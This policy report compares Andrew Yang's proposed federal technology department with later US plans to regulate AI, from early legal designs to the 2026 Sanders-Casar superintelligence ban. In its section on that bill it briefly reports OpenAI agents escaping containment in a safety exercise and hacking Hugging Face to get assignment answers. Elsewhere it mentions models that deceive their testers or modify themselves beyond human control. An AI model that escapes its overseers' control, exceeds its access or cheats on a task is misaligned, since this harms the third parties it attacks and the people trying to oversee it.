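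In March 2023 Yang, along with Elon Musk and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, signed an open letter that called for a six-month pause in AI development. Vanham (2023) interviewed him for Fortune the following month in *‘You can’t trust A.I.’*. Yang wanted to use the pause for "meaningful conversations" about the effects of AI, and he again said that even developers sometimes cannot explain how a system reached its answer. Asked whether business or government should lead on safeguards, he said that "in an ideal world" the government should, because companies exist to make money for shareholders and will use AI to do it. He did not say which part of the government. Vanham pointed out that the National Institute of Standards and Technology had already published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Yang had wanted a new agency to produce that kind of guidance.

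### Yang's proposals in 2026

Yang now runs a company called Noble Mobile and still speaks often about AI. *Andrew Yang calls out Silicon Valley, Democratic leaders over AI* (Sze, 2026) reports that he discussed the threat to jobs and his new memoir in San Francisco in March 2026. At a conference in June, he called the country's leadership on AI "pathetic" and said leaders were repeating the mistakes they had made with social media. In a video of his remarks, *I cannot believe how pathetic our leadership has been on AI* (Fortune, 2026), he also asks whether the coming problem "actually can be reversed", a fear similar to the "point of no return" on his 2020 policy page. He still includes direct payments in his answer to AI, as reported in *Andrew Yang proposes $15K for families as AI transforms US economy* (Scripps News, 2026).

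In September 2026 Yang called for a kill switch for AI systems, rules making companies liable for harm, and waiting periods. He does not seem to have called for a department as well. All three proposals are more concrete than anything he had promised for the department in 2020, and they would bind companies. A waiting period, presumably before a company releases a new model, would help most when companies are in a close race, since guidance is weakest then.

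These measures need a new department less than his earlier plan did. Courts can apply liability rules, and an existing department could order a shutdown. *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, describes a bill that two members of Congress had introduced in July to give that power to the Secretary of Homeland Security. But whoever gives the order has to know when a system has become dangerous, and a waiting period achieves little unless someone competent examines the model during it. Yang's 2020 proposal was mostly about building that competence, which he takes for granted in his newer proposals.

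Bolt (2026) also challenged Yang's command of the technical facts. *Andrew Yang Says AI Has ‘Polluted’ the Internet With Self-Replicating Code*, an article for the conservative site Townhall, disputed his claim that AI had spread self-replicating code across the internet. Even if Bolt is right, the objection addresses only one of Yang's reasons for alarm and leaves the case for liability rules or waiting periods largely unaffected.

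Five days after Bolt's article, lawmakers including Sanders, Yang's rival in 2020, proposed a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

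## Other proposals for a national AI agency, 2014 to 2026

Three lawyers had published designs for a federal AI body before Yang's campaign began. Ryan Calo's Federal Robotics Commission (2014) would mainly have advised state and federal government on the "unique aspects of robotics and artificial intelligence", as quoted in *Annotated Bibliography* (Lenhart and Ramzanali, 2026), a list of more than 20 proposals for a new technology regulator. Yang promised similar guidance, but from a department rather than a commission.

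In a 2016 article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, Matthew Scherer proposed an agency that would certify AI systems as safe. Companies could still have sold uncertified systems, but they would have been strictly liable for harm, so victims would not have had to prove carelessness. Makers of certified systems would have faced only negligence claims. The agency could therefore have influenced companies without the power to ban anything. A similar arrangement would have suited Yang's department, but he did not promise one.

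Andrew Tutt's "An FDA for Algorithms" (2017) went furthest, proposing an agency modeled on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has to approve a new drug before a company can sell it. Tutt's agency would have sorted algorithms by their design, complexity and potential for harm, and kept some off the market until trials had proved them safe and effective. It could also have forced companies to disclose information and restricted how people used their products. Scherer relied on lawsuits to make companies careful, but Tutt, quoted by Lenhart and Ramzanali, thought the courts would be "no match" for the problems algorithms pose.

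### The 2023 Senate hearing

The idea of an AI agency reached a much larger audience on May 16, 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that he would create an agency to license AI models above a certain level of capability and revoke the licenses of companies that broke its safety standards. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the industry, wanted a safety review much like the FDA's before any wide release, and an agency that would monitor products after release and could recall them.

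The third witness, Christina Montgomery of IBM, disagreed. She wanted Congress to regulate risky uses of AI and to build on existing agencies.

Altman's support made the idea respectable, but it also made some people suspicious, since a license that OpenAI could easily afford might keep out smaller rivals. He later wavered, telling another Senate committee in May 2025 that requiring government approval before a release would badly damage America's lead. By September 2026 he was again among the industry leaders calling for more government oversight, according to the Associated Press report *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026).

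### Commissions and licenses

Two months after the hearing, Elizabeth Warren, who ran against Yang in 2020, and the Republican Lindsey Graham introduced a bill to create a Digital Consumer Protection Commission. *Warren, Graham Unveil Bipartisan Bill to Rein in Big Tech* (2023), from Warren's office, describes an independent, bipartisan regulator for the largest online platforms, such as Facebook, Google and Amazon. It would have shared enforcement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department. Dominant platforms would have needed a license to operate and could have lost it for repeatedly breaking the law.

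The bill mostly covered competition, privacy and the treatment of users, so it overlaps more with Yang's Department of the Attention Economy than with his Department of Technology. It went to the Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act of 2023* (2023) records no action after that. It lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

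Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who had led the May hearing, proposed something closer to what Altman had asked for. In September 2023 they published a short framework for an AI law, under which an independent body would license companies developing advanced general-purpose models or models for risky uses such as facial recognition. To keep a license, a company would have had to manage risks, test models before release and report incidents. The body would also have monitored technological developments and AI's effects on employment, two subjects that had worried Yang. Strict conflict-of-interest rules were meant to protect it from capture. The senators never turned the whole framework into a bill.

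Most of these sponsors, unlike Yang, did not propose a Cabinet department. Lenhart and Ramzanali list four bills for new technology regulators, including one from Michael Bennet, another of Yang's 2020 rivals, and none would create such a department. They also list a 2022 paper by Leisel Bogan, a former Senate staffer, which does propose one, a Department of Innovation. It would both regulate the technology industry and encourage innovation, so it would have the same conflict of aims as Yang's Secretary of Technology.

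Even the commission form does not fully protect a regulator from the president. President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic members in March 2025.

### Tests before an agency

In September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal proposed a narrower bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing program for the largest AI models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over a model's code, training data and weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). Those that refused, or released a model without taking part, would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

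This would solve the information problem that Yang left to partnership and goodwill. But the bill only requires companies to take part in the tests, not to pass them. The department would send a company a report on the risks it found, and the company could still release the model.

The senators intended the tests to help Congress decide what to do next. Within 360 days the Secretary of Energy would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, which could include licensing and "a new agency". The secretary would also have to develop options, including nationalization, for dealing with superintelligence, AI that surpasses people at most tasks. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

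Yang wanted to create the institution first and have it work out what the dangers were, whereas Hawley and Blumenthal would collect evidence before choosing an institution. Their order is more sensible if nobody yet knows what a regulator should do, and it is easier to undo, but it leaves the government without power to stop a dangerous release in the meantime. Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 2938*, showed no action on their bill as of June 2026 beyond its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced.

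### A department to enforce a ban

The Department of Artificial Intelligence proposed in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is the closest in form to Yang's proposal. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the bill on September 3, 2026, after a series of incidents in which companies lost control of AI agents. In one, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment.

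Yang wanted innovation to continue under observation, while *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, announces legislation that would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pause would start at once and cover systems trained with 10²⁵ or more calculations. That is a tenth of Hawley and Blumenthal's threshold, and outside estimates suggest that OpenAI's GPT-4 had already passed it in 2023. The pause would end when the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department.

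Companies would also have to submit plans before developing a model and get final approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A scientific board would advise the department, which would work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence. Yang had wanted to avoid an arms race by helping American companies keep up with China. Sanders and Casar would stop American companies first while seeking agreement with other countries, and Casar acknowledged that some people in the industry objected to American companies stopping first.

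The sponsors define superintelligence as a system that could either outperform people at most tasks or plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, had a lower threshold, requiring only that a system match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Hawley and Blumenthal's definition is narrower than both, because it also requires a system to work autonomously for long periods and to have the potential to modify itself in ways that escape human control.

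Sanders and Casar also try to specify how a monitor would recognize a "point of no return" before it arrives, which Yang left open. Their bill lists six "precursor" traits that could lead to superintelligence and bans any system that has even one. The traits include a system's ability to greatly speed up AI research, deceive people, help design weapons of mass destruction and modify its own functions.

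The list may cover far more than its sponsors intend. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the first trait is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and that the sponsors' press release says today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". If so, the bill would make it illegal to develop, possess, fund or use models that the leading companies already have. Reason is hostile to the bill, but the point follows from the sponsors' own words. Supporters could answer that models which speed up AI research are the ones they want to stop. That is defensible but hard to reconcile with Casar's assurance that the bill would not pause all AI.

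The penalties can reach 20 years in prison, and Reason notes that they apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Cappelletti reports that several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

The bill (S. 5493) has not become law, and Cappelletti thought it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. By November Casar was promoting a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI. He hoped some Republicans might support it. S. 5493 and the AI Risk Evaluation Act will both lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

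### How they compare with Yang's department

| Proposal | Legal form | Scope | Strongest power | When government steps in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang (2020) | Executive department | New technology, starting with AI | Guidance | Not specified |
| Warren-Graham bill (2023) | Independent commission | Large online platforms | Revoking a license | Mostly after violations |
| Blumenthal-Hawley framework (2023) | Independent body | Advanced general-purpose models and risky uses | Refusing a license | During development |
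| AI Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Program in the Energy Department | Models above 10²⁶ calculations | Fines for avoiding tests | Before release |
| Sanders-Casar bill (2026) | Executive department | Models from 10²⁵ calculations, and any with a listed trait | Bans, backed by prison | Before development |

Yang's department had the widest scope and the weakest powers. In the earlier example, a company is six weeks from releasing a model that criminals could use to break into computers. Yang's department could have advised the company to wait. Warren and Graham's commission could probably have done nothing, since their bill did not address the dangers of AI models. Under the Blumenthal-Hawley framework, the company would already have had to test the model or risk its license. Under the AI Risk Evaluation Act, the Energy Department would test the model, but the company could release it whatever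 the result. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, the company would have had to submit its plans before it began, and it might be committing a crime by possessing the model, because one of the traits listed in the bill concerns hacking.

Yang's approach persists in Congress. Common Dreams contrasted the Sanders-Casar bill with the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish voluntary guidelines. Casar rejected that approach, telling reporters that relying on companies' voluntary commitments "is not how this works in any other industry".

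### What the government has instead

In late 2026 the United States has no federal department or commission for AI. Several existing bodies do parts of the job Yang had in mind.

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation does the work closest to the monitoring Yang proposed. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. Under terms set that month, it tests models through voluntary agreements with their developers. The center has the technical staff and contact with industry that Yang wanted, but it shares the weakness of his plan, which is that companies can refuse to take part.

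The FTC can compel companies to cooperate. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, seeking documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Yang's department could only have requested this information. But the FTC was using its power over unfair or deceptive business practices, which does not let it approve a model before release, and some of the worst dangers of AI have little to do with deceiving customers.

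The Washington Examiner reported in October 2026 that President Trump had announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on October 4, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The name omits the word "artificial", which Trump had said two weeks earlier makes the technology "sound fake". Like the adviser Yang could have appointed without Congress, the task force can coordinate agencies but has no new power over companies.

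### One agency or many

The usual objection to a single AI agency is that existing regulators know their own sectors. The FDA, for example, can apply what it knows about the harm of a wrong diagnosis to software that reads X-rays. A general AI agency would have to learn medicine, aviation and banking, or defer to the regulators that already understand them. CCIA (2023), a trade association for technology companies, made this objection to the Warren-Graham bill and named seven federal bodies that already regulated the industry. One of the seven, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, mostly writes voluntary standards and is part of the Commerce Department, which is also on the list. The list shows that many agencies have some power over technology, but it doesn't show that any of them is responsible for the safety of an AI model.

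Critics also expect a new agency to add cost and delay. In August 2023 CCIA warned against "more bureaucracy" and an agency that could be used "at the political whims of the power players of the day". The second warning applies more strongly to a department than to the commission CCIA was criticizing, because the president can fire a department's secretary at will.

Companies would have carried on as before while Congress argued about Yang's department, but the Sanders-Casar bill would make them wait until its department was ready. That gives the industry a strong reason to want the department set up quickly. The bill would also give the president a great deal of power. A president who opposed AI could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, and one who opposed regulation could fill them with people who would write weak rules.

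The best reply to the sector argument is that a single general-purpose model can write software, draft contracts and answer medical questions. The FDA may review a medical product built on it, but no sector regulator is responsible for the model itself. Some dangers, such as a model deceiving the people testing it, don't belong to any sector and can appear inside the company before there is a product to regulate.

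This reply is convincing, but it supports only a single competent body for the most capable models, which is less than Yang's department. Sector regulators can go on overseeing particular uses. An existing agency could serve as that body. The Energy Department's laboratories already have powerful computers and long experience with classified weapons research, which is presumably why Hawley and Blumenthal chose the department. The argument also doesn't extend to technology in general, since the Federal Aviation Administration already regulates drones and the FDA gene therapies. Yang therefore had better reasons for starting with AI than for wanting to cover everything else later.

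Yang's separation of AI from social media is harder to defend. Lenhart and Ramzanali note that Public Knowledge, a consumer group, suggested in 2025 that one agency should handle both digital platforms and AI tools. A single agency would avoid the overlap between Yang's two departments, but it might have to divide its attention between catastrophic risks and complaints about social media.

In 2025, Lenhart ran a workshop on two problems common to these proposals: how a new agency would cooperate efficiently with existing ones, and how it would make quick decisions that depend on value judgments. Yang did not address either problem in detail.

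### Did later sponsors draw on Yang?

There is no evidence that these bills drew on Yang's proposal. Warren's announcement of her bill, the text of the AI Risk Evaluation Act, and Roll Call's account of the Sanders-Casar bill do not mention him. Bills rarely credit their sources, so this proves little by itself. Lenhart and Ramzanali also leave Yang out of their list, but they leave out Scherer too, and a campaign page is not the kind of source they were mainly collecting.

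Sanders, Warren and Bennet all ran against Yang and could easily have heard of his department. But Warren and Bennet proposed their bills in response to the power of the big internet platforms, and Sanders proposed his in response to AI agents that had escaped their developers' control. Hawley and Blumenthal had heard Altman and Marcus argue for an agency at their own hearing. The later proposals resemble Yang's in places, but not because he influenced them. Calo, Scherer and Tutt had reached similar ideas before him, so later politicians could have done the same without his help.
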